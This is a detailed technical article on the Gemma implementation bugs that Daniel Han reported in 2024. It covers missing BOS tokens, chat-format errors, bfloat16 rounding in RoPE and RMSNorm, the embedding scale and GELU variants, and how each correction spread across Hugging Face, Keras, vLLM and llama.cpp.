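# Daniel Han's March 2024 report of implementation bugs in Google's Gemma

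## Gemma's release and the eight faults Han reported

Gemma is a family of language models that Google released on 21 February 2024. On 6 March, the brothers Daniel and Michael Han published Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), a list of eight faults in the code that ran Gemma, in its documentation and in the usual ways of feeding it text. The faults were in the input text and in the arithmetic that programs carried out, not in the trained model itself, so the same model could give different answers in different programs.

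### One set of weights, several programs

Gemma came in two sizes, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On the day of the release, Willison (2024) noted in *Gemma* that Google had trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the larger on 6 trillion. Each size came as a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer requests in a chat. Developers could immediately load all four models through Hugging Face's model library, Transformers. Hugging Face announced the addition in its *v4.38* release notes.

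Google released Gemma's weights but not its training code. Raschka (2024), in *Research papers in February 2024*, compared Gemma with OLMo, another new model, whose developers shared everything, including the training code and log files. Outsiders could not simply look up exactly how Google had computed something during Gemma's training.

A checkpoint is the file of trained weights that a developer releases. It consists of large tables of numbers and usually comes with a short configuration file that gives the sizes and a few settings. Running the checkpoint requires a program, called an implementation, that turns the checkpoint and an input text into outputs. The implementation determines when to use each table, what to do between one table and the next, and how many digits to keep.

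An implementation of Gemma first splits the text into tokens and puts a "beginning of sequence" (BOS) token in front. It looks up a vector for each token, 2,048 numbers long in the small model and 3,072 in the large one, and multiplies each vector by the square root of that length. The vectors then pass through 18 layers in the small model or 28 in the large. Each layer first applies RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies the result by learned weights. Attention then mixes information between tokens. Because attention takes little account of word order, the program also rotates some of the vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, a method called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. After a second RMSNorm, a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately, using a nonlinear function called GELU. Finally, the program computes a score for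 each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024) gives these dimensions and reports that Google trained the models on stretches of up to 8,192 tokens.

Training adjusts the weights to suit the specific operations used, including rounding. If a program replaces one function with a similar one, it still runs without warning and may produce readable text, but the weights no longer match the computation. Han used GELU as the example in *Low Level Technicals of LLMs*, a 2024 workshop. The function has an exact form and an approximation that uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Some programs for Gemma used the exact form and others the approximation, and Han asked which was correct. The answer depends on which form Google used in training, so if Google used the approximation, the exact formula is an error for Gemma.

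Gemma had several implementations from the start. Google DeepMind wrote its own in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. This is the reference implementation, the standard for the others, because outsiders had nothing closer to the code that trained the model. Google also wanted to reach the many developers who work in other libraries. At launch Gemma ran in JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow, according to Lambert (2024), in *Gemma Google ships it*. Gemma also had a version for Keras, a library that runs on top of such frameworks. Google kept a separate PyTorch version in its own repository, and Hugging Face had a version in its Transformers library. Each of these is a port, a rewrite of the reference implementation for another library.

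Moving weights from one port to another is routine. Google's *Fine-tuning Gemma 2 with Keras* describes software that did it on the fly for a later generation of the model. The computation had no such converter, so developers had to rewrite it for each port. By Han's account, they copied from the code for Llama and Mistral, two similar earlier open models, and so missed places where Gemma does things differently.

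### How the faults came to light

Unsloth is a library for fine-tuning, which means further training of a released checkpoint on new data. The Han brothers launched it in December 2023, and in early March 2024 they described themselves as a team of two with no revenue or funding. They advertised that Unsloth made fine-tuning about twice as fast without approximations, and that it used much less memory, little enough to run on the graphics chips Google provides for free. Because they rewrite a model's computation by hand to speed it up without approximating it, they have to know exactly what that computation is.

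On 26 February, five days after the release, the brothers added Gemma to the library. Unsloth's *2.4x faster Gemma + 58% less VRAM* (2024) lists the changes this required, though it describes Gemma as very similar to Llama at first glance. Gemma uses a different activation function, multiplies the token vectors by the square root of their dimension, and has its own markers for the start and end of a chat turn. Its RMSNorm multiplies by the learned weights plus one, whereas Llama's multiplies by the weights alone. All four differences reappear in the list of eight faults. The brothers wrote that they doubted the "plus one" had any effect on performance, but item four of the list, published nine days later, concerned the numerical precision of that step.

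The same post already reports one real fault. In Transformers, a low-precision number format made token positions inaccurate in long texts, in both Llama and Gemma, and the brothers had sent Hugging Face a fix.

Unsloth wrote in March that the brothers kept looking because of "discrepancies in loss values". The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in the training text, and fine-tuning consists of lowering it. Two programs that load the same checkpoint and read the same batch of text should report almost the same loss before any further training. If the losses differ by more than a trace of rounding, the programs are computing different things. Other people were having trouble too. AINews' *Fixing Gemma* (2024), an issue of a newsletter for AI engineers, called the model "widely known to be unstable for finetuning". Instability has many possible causes, including a badly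 chosen learning rate, so the brothers could tell from the losses alone that something was wrong, but couldn't identify the cause.

Their accounts of the order in which they found the bugs are not fully consistent. At the workshop Han said GELU was the first bug they found, the subject of their first X post about Gemma, and probably the main reason they looked for others. Yet the post of 26 February describes the fault in token positions and does not report one in GELU. GELU may only have been the first fault they publicized. Either way, the brothers at first thought it was an isolated problem, then found more, and Daniel Han gathered them in a longer thread on X. The blog post of 6 March followed, and describes the work as done over the past week. By then Hugging Face had released one correction and others were waiting for review.

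The response was warm for a report of this kind. On 11 March, AINews praised the "extreme attention to detail" behind the finds. The post reached Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the same day and collected 166 points, according to the aggregator Plushcap. Unsloth's own debut there in December had collected three. Han later referred offhandedly to the whole campaign as "some tweets" in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama, & Phi 3*, a short talk he gave the day after the workshop.

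### Reading three programs side by side

The method was simple but laborious. Han told the workshop to open the DeepMind, Hugging Face and Keras implementations in separate windows and compare, line by line, what each does at the same point in the computation. Most lines agree or differ only in style. Where they differ in substance, at least one implementation departs from how Google trained the model, and the person comparing them has to work out which.

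Han called working out which implementation was correct guessing, and the most painful part of the job. He asked the maintainers at Hugging Face and checked the technical paper, and where neither helped, he assumed that DeepMind's code was right. Choosing the version that most ports used would have given the wrong answer for GELU, because Google's PyTorch port and Hugging Face both used the exact form, while the Keras port used the correct approximation.

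Han did not think a program could do the search instead, because each difference between implementations comes from a choice someone made, and a tool cannot determine which choice Google's trainers made. He did allow that one could try every combination of fixes and keep whichever brings the outputs closest to the reference. But that requires already knowing which implementation to trust. Practice also helps. Han said that reading a new model's code had once taken him many days and now took about ten minutes, but he admitted that working this fast leads him to make mistakes. In a public post about Grok, another company's model, he had mixed up a multiplication and a division.

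The weak point in these comparisons is the assumption that DeepMind's published code matches the code Google used to train Gemma. The published code is the best available evidence of how Gemma was trained, and for most of the eight reported faults it is the only evidence. If it differed from the internal training code at some step, comparing ports with it would not reveal the difference.

### Number formats

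Most of the list concerns rounding, which depends on how a computer stores numbers. A number such as 55.4256 is stored in binary scientific notation, as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Its value is ±2ᵏ × (1 + f), where the exponent bits set k and the fraction bits set f, which ranges from 0 to just below 1. Float32 uses 32 bits, with 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Bfloat16 uses 16 bits and keeps all 8 exponent bits, so it covers about the same range of sizes, but it has only 7 fraction bits.

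Seven bits allow 2⁷ = 128 different values of f. These divide the interval from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹, which has length 2ᵏ, into 128 equal steps, so the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers there is 2ᵏ / 2⁷ = 2ᵏ⁻⁷. The gap is 1/128, or about 0.008, between 1 and 2, and it doubles with every power of two. It is 1 between 128 and 256, and beyond 256 the format can't represent every whole number. Between 4,096 and 8,192 the gap is 32. In float32 the gap is 2ᵏ⁻²³, which is 65,536 times finer.

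People use bfloat16 despite its coarseness because it takes half the memory of float32 and chips multiply it faster. Han's rule of thumb is that the circuitry for a multiplication grows with the exponent bits plus the square of the fraction bits. This gives 8 + 23² = 537 for float32 and 8 + 7² = 57 for bfloat16, a ratio he rounds to ten. The ratio is an estimate for the circuitry, and real programs gain less because they also spend time moving data.

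The usual compromise is to keep most numbers in bfloat16 and switch to float32 for steps that are sensitive to rounding. Converting a number from bfloat16 to float32, called upcasting, doesn't change its value, because float32 can represent every bfloat16 number exactly, but it can't restore digits that an earlier step rounded away. Converting from float32 to bfloat16, called downcasting, rounds the number to the nearest one that bfloat16 can represent. Two programs can therefore follow the same formula and get different results if one downcasts before a multiplication and the other downcasts after it.

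### The eight items

Unsloth published its list unsorted. Sorting it by whose code or text each item concerns shows how mixed it is.

| No. | Fault | Whose code or text | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The input lacks the BOS token at its start | Users' prompts and fine-tuning scripts | Usage |
| 2 | The chat format has a stray word, "model", after the end-of-turn marker | Google's technical report | Documentation |
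| 3 | The scaling factor √3072 = 55.4256 becomes 55.5 in bfloat16 | Google DeepMind's reference implementation | Quirk of the reference that ports must copy |
| 4 | RMSNorm downcasts too early, before it multiplies by the weights plus one | Ports that reused Llama and Mistral code, Hugging Face's among them | Port's departure from the reference |
| 5 | Token positions pass through bfloat16 and lose their exact values | Keras | Port's departure from the reference |
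| 6 | The set-up of RoPE multiplies by a reciprocal, a × (1/x), where DeepMind's code divides, a/x | Ports that take the reciprocal first | Port's departure from the reference |
| 7 | RoPE runs in bfloat16 instead of float32 | Hugging Face Transformers | Port's departure from the reference |
| 8 | GELU has its exact form instead of the tanh approximation | Hugging Face Transformers and Google's PyTorch port | Port's departure from the reference |

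Gemma had more than one implementation, and two of the eight items are not about code, so AINews oversimplified when it credited Han with eight bugs "in the implementation". Items 5 and 7 are essentially the same mistake, made by two teams in two libraries, as Unsloth pointed out. Han was not strict about the count either, and at the workshop he put it at "nine or something". Some of the departures from the original model were in Google's own ports, item 5 in Keras and item 8 in the PyTorch version, so even the company that trained Gemma did not reliably reproduce its computation.

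Item 3 differs from the others because the less accurate value may be the right one to use. Unsloth introduced it as a precision problem, and 55.5 is a less accurate square root of 3,072 than 55.4256. But DeepMind's code does the rounding, and if Google trained Gemma with the rounded factor, a port that computes the more accurate value introduces an error.

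## Faults in the prompt and in token positions

The BOS token and the chat format are part of Gemma's input, so users could correct faults in them without changing the program that runs the model. The program itself computes token positions, and errors in them were harder to notice because they mainly affect long texts.

### The missing BOS token

Gemma expects every input to start with the BOS token, which is number 2 in the vocabulary according to the documentation of MindNLP, another library with a port of Gemma. The token stands for no text, but it affects every later token because attention passes information forward from earlier tokens. Attention divides a fixed total weight among those earlier tokens, and in many transformers a large share goes to the first token when no other is relevant. If the BOS token is missing, that share falls on an ordinary word. Gemma's parameters are suited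 to inputs that start with the BOS token, so without it the model predicts the next token less well and the loss rises. Fine-tuning can then lower the loss partly by adapting the parameters to the missing token, which teaches the model nothing about the new data.

Unsloth compared two fine-tuning runs, one with the BOS token and one without, and the loss was higher without it. The brothers published both loss curves and called adding the token the "most important caveat for finetuning". They also tried packing, which joins several short training examples into one long sequence to save computation. Packing worked, but with a higher base loss. They guessed that Google might no longer pack training data as it had for T5, an earlier model. Packing can also change the loss by letting tokens attend to unrelated text from the previous example.

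Users could easily leave out the BOS token by following Google's instructions. *Gemma: Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology* (Gemma Team, Google, 2024), the technical report, lists four elements of the chat format: the words "user" and "model", and the markers for the start and end of a turn. The BOS token is not in the list or in the sample dialogue. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually add it, but a user can switch this off. On Hugging Face's discussion page for Gemma 7B, one user opened a thread titled "add_special_tokens=False results in poor generation".

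A script that converted Gemma to the file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, had not set the BOS token or the end-of-sequence token. *convert_hf : fix Gemma v1 conversion*, by compilade, corrected this.

### The knock-knock test

The instruction-tuned models were also trained on conversations in a particular layout. Each turn consists of a start-of-turn marker, the word "user" or "model", a newline, the message and an end-of-turn marker. To get a reply, a program ends the prompt with a start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and a newline. The Gemma Team warned that a prompt without this formatting would be unlike the training examples and would "very likely produce worse generations".

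According to the Han brothers, the technical report laid out the prompt incorrectly, placing the word "model" directly after an end-of-turn marker. They tested this on the report's sample dialogue, a knock-knock joke in which the user gives the name Gemma and the model should answer "Gemma who?" Unsloth published the model's output for four prompt formats.

| Format of the prompt | Gemma's output |
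|---|---|
| BOS token, newline after "model", plain end-of-turn marker | "Gemma who?" |
| No BOS token | "Knock knock." |
| BOS token, but no newline after "model" | A newline, then "Sure, here is the complete response:" |
| BOS token, but the word "model" after the end-of-turn marker | "Gemma what?" |

Without the BOS token, the model went back to the start of the joke. Without the newline, it generated the newline itself and then an opening unrelated to the joke. The stray "model" changed only one word of the output. The brothers reasoned that if the reply printed in Google's report was right, the format that reproduced it was the intended one. They concluded that the extra "model" was a typo and that Gemma needed both the BOS token and the newline.

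The test alone is weak evidence because it consists of one joke with one published output per format, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The opening "Sure," in one reply may also be due as much to a general tendency of the model as to the missing newline. Google's *gemma 1.1 2b it*, the page for a retrained version, mentions a change to stop responses from always starting with that word.

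Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* defines the separator between turns as the end-of-turn marker plus a newline, with no "model" in between. It also requires a newline after the word "model" at the end of a prompt, although a sample prompt on the same page omits that newline. The documentation doesn't mention the BOS token.

The typo is gone from the arXiv version of the technical report, where the sample dialogue closes each turn with the plain marker. That version includes results for Gemma 1.1, so Google revised the report after the original release, but nothing in it links the correction to the brothers' post.

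### The doubled BOS token

People who add the BOS token by hand can end up with two. Software for chat models usually stores the layout of a conversation as a chat template, which a program fills with the messages. If the template already contains a BOS token and the tokenizer adds another, the input starts with both.

In *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama, & Phi 3*, Han discussed the doubled BOS token mainly as a mistake people made when fine-tuning Llama 3, but he said it also affected Gemma and Mistral. According to Han, if a developer fine-tunes a model on inputs with two BOS tokens and users then run it with one, accuracy falls because the prompt no longer matches the training. He gave no figures for the loss. The error is easy to detect in Gemma because the input begins with token number 2 twice. Han said that Unsloth removed the extra token automatically and that llama.cpp had begun to warn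 users about it.

Brummer (2026) reported in *Gemma 4 Mobile Development*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Ollama, a program for running models locally, often added a BOS token when Gemma 4's template already had one. The model then became repetitive or looped on a single word. The evidence is weak because it comes from one user, and the post still contains an editing note to its author that a chatbot seems to have written. But the mechanism is the one Han described in 2024.

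Parts of the prompt can still be left out or duplicated because several programs can add them. Google's *Chat with Gemma* explains that chat software usually inserts the turn markers automatically, but a developer who sends text straight to the tokenizer has to add them. Gemma 4 also uses new markers, described in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, so a prompt written by hand for an older Gemma has the wrong markers for Gemma 4.

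### How RoPE turns a position into an angle

A prompt as short as a knock-knock joke would hardly reveal the faults in RoPE, whose effects grow with the length of the text. RoPE acts on queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to determine how much information one token takes from another. In Gemma each of these vectors has d = 256 numbers, which RoPE divides into 128 pairs. Each pair gives the coordinates of a point in a plane. For the token at position m, the program rotates pair i, where i runs from 0 to 127, through the angle

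m × 10000^(−2i/d) radians.

Pair 0 turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle about every 6.3 tokens. Pair 64 turns by 0.01 radians per token. Pair 127 turns by about 0.0001 radians per token, so it covers less than one radian over Gemma's full context of 8,192 tokens.

When attention compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the result depends on the difference between their angles, (m − n) × 10000^(−2i/d). This difference reflects the distance between the two tokens, whatever their absolute positions. The fast-rotating pairs distinguish nearby tokens, and the slow-rotating pairs roughly measure longer distances.

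### How two tokens end up at one position

Between 4,096 and 8,192, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 32. Position 8,190 lies between 8,160 and 8,192, and the nearer of the two is 8,192. Position 8,191 also rounds to 8,192. The two tokens now get identical rotations, so their positions no longer distinguish them. The resulting errors differ greatly from pair to pair:

| Pair | Rotation per token (radians) | Error at position 8,190 (radians) | Error at position 8,191 (radians) |
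|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 127 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

An error of 2 radians is about 115 degrees. The slow pairs hardly change, which helps explain why a model with this fault can still write readable text. It retains roughly accurate information about which part of a long document a word comes from, but loses the exact order of nearby words.

Positions up to 256 remain exact, but the last 16, from 8,176 to 8,191, all round to 8,192. After rounding, the 8,192 positions in a full-length input have only 897 different values. Rounding can also increase the distance between adjacent tokens. Position 8,175 becomes 8,160 and position 8,176 becomes 8,192, so the two tokens appear to be 32 positions apart.

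At the 2024 workshop, Han showed a printout in which the last three positions were all 8,192 instead of 8,189, 8,190 and 8,191. He also pointed out that 8,192 is out of bounds, because programs count positions from zero and the last valid position in a text of 8,192 tokens is 8,191. The formula still gives an angle for 8,192, but a program that looks up angles in a table with 8,192 rows would have no row for it.

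Converting the rounded positions back to float32 cannot repair them, since both tokens then have the position 8192.0. A program has to keep the positions as integers or in float32 until it has computed the sines and cosines of the angles. Float32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, far beyond Gemma's longest input. Converting the sines and cosines to bfloat16 afterwards does little harm, because they lie between −1 and 1, where rounding changes a number by at most 0.002.

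### The three RoPE faults

The Keras port of Gemma had the fault in this example. It converted the token positions to bfloat16 when a user chose the library's mixed-precision mode. DeepMind's code keeps them as 32-bit integers, which Unsloth confirmed on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

Hugging Face's Transformers library ran RoPE itself in bfloat16. Doing the whole calculation in that format rounds the angles as well as the positions. Angles between 128 and 256 radians become whole numbers, which can shift them by half a radian, so errors appear even before position 256. Han later called the RoPE correction the most important of the Gemma fixes, and said that the same rule against downcasting now applied to all architectures. For example, a comment in a May 2024 revision of Transformers' code for a model from another company, Cohere, reads "Force float32 since bfloat16 loses precision on long contexts"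 (Zucker, 2024).

The third fault, multiplying by a reciprocal, is far smaller. DeepMind's code divides the position m by 10000^(2i/d). A port can compute and store the reciprocal, 1/10000^(2i/d), then multiply each position by it, as the Cohere code does. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but in float32 the division rounds only once, while the other method rounds both the reciprocal and the product.

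Near 8,191, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, apart, so the two methods can give angles that differ by about 0.0005 radians. Pair 0 is unaffected because its divisor is exactly 1. Pair 1 can be affected, since its angle at position 8,191 is about 7,622 radians, where the spacing is the same.

In the example, rounding the positions caused errors of 1 and 2 radians, which are 2,000 and 4,000 times as large as 0.0005 radians. Even rounding the sines and cosines to bfloat16 can cause an error larger than 0.0005. This fits Unsloth's observation that following DeepMind's division reduced the error "quite a bit" in float32 but had only "some effect" in mixed precision.

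### The same rounding error in an image generator

In 2026, developers found the rounding of positions again in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. It affected Ideogram 4, which numbers the parts of an image from 65,536 upwards to keep them apart from the positions of text. At that size, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 512 apart. *Fix Ideogram4MRoPE collapsing under torch.autocast (compute rotary in float32)* explains that the parts of the image all received the same position, so the model lost all spatial information and the output degenerated to a flat colour. The complete collapse happens for grids up to about 256 positions wide, not 512 as the description of the fix says, because numbers above 65,792 round up to 66,048.

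The code already converted the numbers to float32 before multiplying them. But when a user turned on autocast, a PyTorch feature that runs certain operations in a less precise format to save time, the multiplication ran in bfloat16 anyway. A line-by-line comparison of the kind Han taught could easily miss this, because the code does contain the conversion to float32.

The developers first switched autocast off for this calculation. After a review, they instead used float64, a 64-bit format that autocast does not downcast. After another review, they went back to switching autocast off, eventually only around the multiplication. Transformers already protected its RoPE code in a similar way. The developers also added a test that fails on the old code, and made the same change for three other models, ERNIE-Image, Helios and Cosmos3, where autocast could corrupt positions above 256.

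## Faults in rounding and in the activation function

More precise arithmetic fixed the RoPE faults, but greater precision isn't always right, because a checkpoint is fitted to the arithmetic Google used to train it. DeepMind's code uses less accurate methods than it could to scale the token vectors and compute GELU. In RMSNorm, the more precise order of operations is correct for Gemma but not for Llama.

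### The embedding scale

The larger Gemma model multiplies each token's vector by √3072 = 55.4256. Bfloat16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so this factor rounds to 55.5, which is about 0.13% too large. In the smaller model, √2048 = 45.2548 rounds to 45.25, an error of only 0.01%.

Unsloth traced the rounding to one line of DeepMind's code, which computes the square root and then converts it to the token vectors' format. The factor therefore depends on the format in which the user runs the model. It is 55.5 in bfloat16, 55.4375 in float16 (another 16-bit format, with 10 fraction bits) and 55.4256 in float32.

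A port that uses 55.4256 instead of 55.5 in a bfloat16 run has a more accurate square root but reproduces Gemma less faithfully. The RMSNorm at the start of the first layer removes any common factor by dividing each vector by its own size. However, each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the running sum still contains the token vector at its original scale. With 55.4256, that vector counts for 0.13% less relative to everything the layers add. If Google trained Gemma in bfloat16, it adjusted the layers to the balance that 55.5 produces.

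The program also rounds each product to bfloat16, so the individual numbers don't all shrink by 0.13%. The changed factor moves some of them to the neighbouring bfloat16 value, a change of 0.4 to 0.8%, and leaves the rest as they were. The chance that a number moves is roughly between a sixth and a third, depending on where it lies between two powers of two.

Hugging Face copied the rounding on purpose in its later code for Gemma 2. The code converts the square root to the model's number format before multiplying, with a comment that 55.4256 becomes 55.5. The comment gives the format as float16, but 55.5 is the bfloat16 value. The comment is still useful because a programmer who saw the line unexplained could easily mistake the rounding for an oversight and remove it.

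Not every port rounds. In llama.cpp, the file *gemma embedding.cpp*, which runs a Gemma model that turns text into vectors, multiplies by the unrounded square root. This matches DeepMind's published line of code as long as the program keeps its vectors in float32. But if training used 55.5, DeepMind's own code departs from training when run in float32, and a float32 port can match only one of the two.

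Gemma 4 also has embeddings for each layer, with their own square-root factor. A 2026 change to Transformers, shown on the code-comparison site SemanticDiff, adds an explanation of the factor and the steps around it, on the grounds that sparse documentation made them hard for llama.cpp and other outside implementations to get right.

### The order of operations in RMSNorm

RMSNorm keeps the numbers in a vector at a manageable size. Han gave the example of a value that doubles at every layer and eventually exceeds what the format can hold, unless something divides it back down. For a vector x, Gemma computes

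yᵢ = xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε) × (1 + wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the learned weight for the i-th number and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁶ in Hugging Face's code, that prevents division by zero. A weight of 0 leaves the normalized number as it is.

Llama multiplies by w alone, so a weight of 1 changes nothing. Gemma multiplies by 1 + w, which lets a bfloat16 file record small adjustments much more finely. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.000015 apart near 0.003, which the format stores as roughly 0.003006, but 0.0078 apart just above 1.

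That advantage is lost if the program adds the 1 in bfloat16. With w = 0.003, the sum is 1.003, which rounds to exactly 1 because the next bfloat16 value is about 1.0078. The learned weight then has no effect. The same happens to every weight between about −0.002 and 0.0039. Rounding increases a weight of 0.005 to 0.0078, over 50% more than its trained value.

Llama's code also downcasts earlier than Gemma's reference implementation. It normalizes the vector in float32, converts the result to the lower precision, and then multiplies by the weight. Gemma's implementation adds 1 to the weight and multiplies in float32, then downcasts at the end. With a normalized value of 1.5 and a weight of 0.003, Gemma's order gives 1.5045, which rounds to 1.5078 in bfloat16. Llama's order, with the 1 added in bfloat16, gives 1.5 because 1.003 rounds to 1. With a normalized value of 1.2 and the same weight,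 both orders give 1.2031.

So the early downcast often leaves a result unchanged, but over many inputs its effect is systematic. Rounding at the end moves some results up a step and not others, so on average they keep the 0.3% increase that the weight calls for. If the program rounds 1.003 to 1 beforehand, no input gets the increase. The small Gemma model applies RMSNorm 37 times between input and output, twice in each of its 18 layers and once after the last, and the large one applies it 57 times.

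The port writers' mistake is easy to make. Adding "1 +" before the weight in Llama's normalization code gives a formula that is correct on paper. The early downcast in that code doesn't look suspicious either, because it is correct for Llama, whose weights were trained with it.

Hugging Face's corrected version converts the input to float32, normalizes it, computes `output * (1.0 + self.weight.float())`, and converts the result back to the input's original format. A comment beside the code contrasts the two orders of operations. In *fixing import for modeling_gemma.py*, the developer zifei9 deleted a pasted copy of these lines from a modified Gemma and imported the library's own version instead. Imported code receives later corrections when the library is updated, which a pasted copy does not.

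vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once, likewise has a separate normalization class for Gemma. Its documentation lists just two differences from the ordinary class, the added 1 and the later downcast. The code in vLLM carries the same comment about Llama and Gemma as Hugging Face's, with a link to the discussion of the correction there.

A model that loses some of its smallest normalization weights to rounding can still write fluent text, but adding the 1 incorrectly has far more visible results. When llama.cpp converts Gemma to its own file format, it adds 1 to the normalization weights in advance. vLLM expected the original weights and added 1 again when it read these files, so it multiplied by 2 + w, about twice the intended factor when w is small. In January 2026 the developer kitaekatt reported that Gemma 2 produced gibberish when loaded this way, and proposed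 subtracting 1 when vLLM loads the file.

### Two forms of GELU

GELU multiplies a number x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged, and large negative numbers come out close to zero. The exact form uses the error function, erf:

GELU(x) = (x/2) × [1 + erf(x/√2)].

The approximation replaces it with a hyperbolic tangent:

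GELU(x) ≈ (x/2) × [1 + tanh(√(2/π) × (x + 0.044715x³))].

At x = 1 the exact form gives 0.84134 and the approximation 0.84119. The difference is largest near x = −2.7 and x = 2.7, where it is a little under 0.0005.

| x | Exact form | Tanh form | Difference | Gap between bfloat16 numbers of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.7 | −0.00936 | −0.00889 | 0.00047 | 0.00006 |
| −1 | −0.15866 | −0.15881 | 0.00015 | 0.001 |
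| 1 | 0.84134 | 0.84119 | 0.00015 | 0.004 |
| 2.7 | 2.69064 | 2.69111 | 0.00047 | 0.016 |

For most of the positive inputs in the table, bfloat16 is too coarse to show the difference between the two forms. At x = 1, both round to 0.8398. Negative inputs give outputs near zero, where bfloat16 is much finer, so the difference remains after rounding. At x = −2.7 the difference is 5% of the output, though its absolute size is the same as at x = 2.7.

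Gemma's feed-forward network uses GeGLU, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The network computes two sets of numbers from each vector, applies GELU to one set, and multiplies the results by the other. An error in GELU's output therefore grows or shrinks with the number that multiplies it.

Different library defaults may explain why Keras used the tanh approximation of GELU while Google's PyTorch port and Hugging Face used the exact form. JAX's built-in GELU defaults to the approximation and PyTorch's defaults to the exact form, so a port that keeps the same function name can compute something different.

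Han chose the approximate form for Gemma because DeepMind's code uses it, and his usual rule was to follow that code. The mismatch was easy to miss because the function is named GELU in both versions and the two curves almost coincide. When Han plotted them at the workshop in Desmos, an online graphing calculator, they looked like a single line. Their derivatives, which fine-tuning depends on, also lined up. He then used Desmos to integrate the difference over the whole number line and got about 10⁻¹⁶. That figure greatly understates the mismatch, because positive and negative differences cancel in an integral and a calculator can only approximate one over an infinite range. The values in the table are a better guide.

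### Small effects and fidelity to training

These differences may be too small to count as bugs. The larger model's scale factor is off by 0.13%, the two forms of GELU always differ by less than 0.0005, and rounding to bfloat16 can change any number by up to 0.4% anyway.

When someone at the workshop asked Han whether the corrected normalization was more accurate, he said he didn't know but guessed that the effect was small. He had changed the normalization to match Gemma's, explaining that "you must follow what the original implementation does." He described the effect of the GELU correction as very small too.

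Following this rule is worthwhile even when each correction does little. Ordinary rounding errors fall in both directions and partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products. A wrong scale factor or a vanished weight shifts the same quantities in the same direction for every token, so its effects cancel less. Tolerating small known differences also makes larger faults harder to find, because a discrepancy between a port and the reference could come from those differences or from something more serious.

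Han measured how far the outputs of a port were from DeepMind's. In places, correcting RoPE while keeping the exact GELU gave a smaller error than the full set of corrections. He chose the full set anyway, because it matched the original implementation. He explained that several errors were present at once and compounded. An incorrect function can then partly offset another error, and the apparent benefit may disappear once someone corrects that other error. Han conceded that a different selection of fixes might give a lower training loss.

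A developer can choose the activation function freely before training. Han cited research in which the choice made little difference to how well a model learned, so Google could presumably have trained Gemma with the exact GELU and got a similar model. Once Google had trained the weights with the approximation, the two versions were no longer interchangeable.

By the same logic, even a mistake can become part of a model. Han mentioned TinyLlama, a small open model whose training was about 80% complete when its developers found a fault in how they split text into tokens. He advised developers in this position who had already spent millions of dollars to carry on with the fault and release the model that way. Anyone who ran such a model with a corrected tokenizer would be giving it input unlike its training data.

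Fine-tuned versions of Gemma complicate the rule slightly. Fine-tuning Gemma in a port with the exact GELU adjusts the weights, at least a little, to that function. Switching the resulting checkpoint to the tanh form restores what Google used but no longer matches the most recent training. The mismatch is probably negligible for GELU because the two forms are so close, but the developer needs to know which version of the port produced the checkpoint. Han (2026) applied similar reasoning to test scores in a later talk, *Special topics in Kernels, RL, Reward Hacking in Agents*, saying that how capable a model appears depends partly on the numerical precision and software used to run it.

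## The fixes adopted and the evidence that they helped

Hugging Face adopted most of Han's code corrections in the spring of 2024. Google's response is harder to trace. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether the fixes improved Gemma's answers, so the main evidence is Han's graph of how closely a port of Gemma matched DeepMind's code.

When Unsloth published the list on 6 March, only its own free notebooks contained all the fixes. They spread unevenly from there.

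| No. | Fault | What became of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing BOS token | Mostly up to users; Transformers 4.43 corrected one cause |
| 2 | Stray "model" in the technical report | Gone from the arXiv version |
| 3 | Embedding scale | Transformers, pull request 29402 |
| 4 | Early downcast in RMSNorm | Transformers, pull request 29402 |
| 5 | Rounded positions in Keras | Unclear |
| 6 | Reciprocal instead of division in RoPE | Unclear |
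| 7 | RoPE in bfloat16 | Transformers 4.38.2, pull request 29285 |
| 8 | Exact GELU | Transformers, pull request 29402; unclear for Google's PyTorch port |

### Two pull requests at Hugging Face

Han's first pull request (a proposed code change that maintainers review before merging), number 29285, moved the RoPE calculation to float32. Hugging Face released the change in Transformers 4.38.2, within nine days of the Han brothers' first post about the fault. On Hugging Face's *Releases* page, the maintainers agreed that RoPE "should always be in float32".

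The maintainers said the release restored backward compatibility for both Llama and Gemma after a "new change of paradigm" in RoPE. Llama was in the library before Gemma, so the fault probably came from a recent rewrite of the RoPE code rather than from anything specific to Gemma.

The same pull request converted Gemma's logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, to float32. To compute the loss, a program takes the exponential of each score and adds up all 256,000 results, a step that is sensitive to rounding. The conversion prevents further loss of precision in the sum, but it can't restore digits already lost. It also doubles the memory the scores take up, from about 4.2 gigabytes in bfloat16 to 8.4 in float32 for a text of 8,192 tokens.

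Someone had to look for the bugs Han reported, because a program with rounded positions or the wrong GELU keeps running. A different mistake in the port was easier to notice because it stopped the program with an error message. In one of the library's methods of computing attention, the code tried to arrange the output as vectors of 3,072 numbers, but the larger Gemma has 16 attention heads that produce 256 numbers each, or 4,096 per token. Hugging Face fixed this in its first patch, 4.38.1.

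The RoPE correction needed a further adjustment for Apple's chips, where a follow-up fix at Hugging Face changed how the code switches off autocast.

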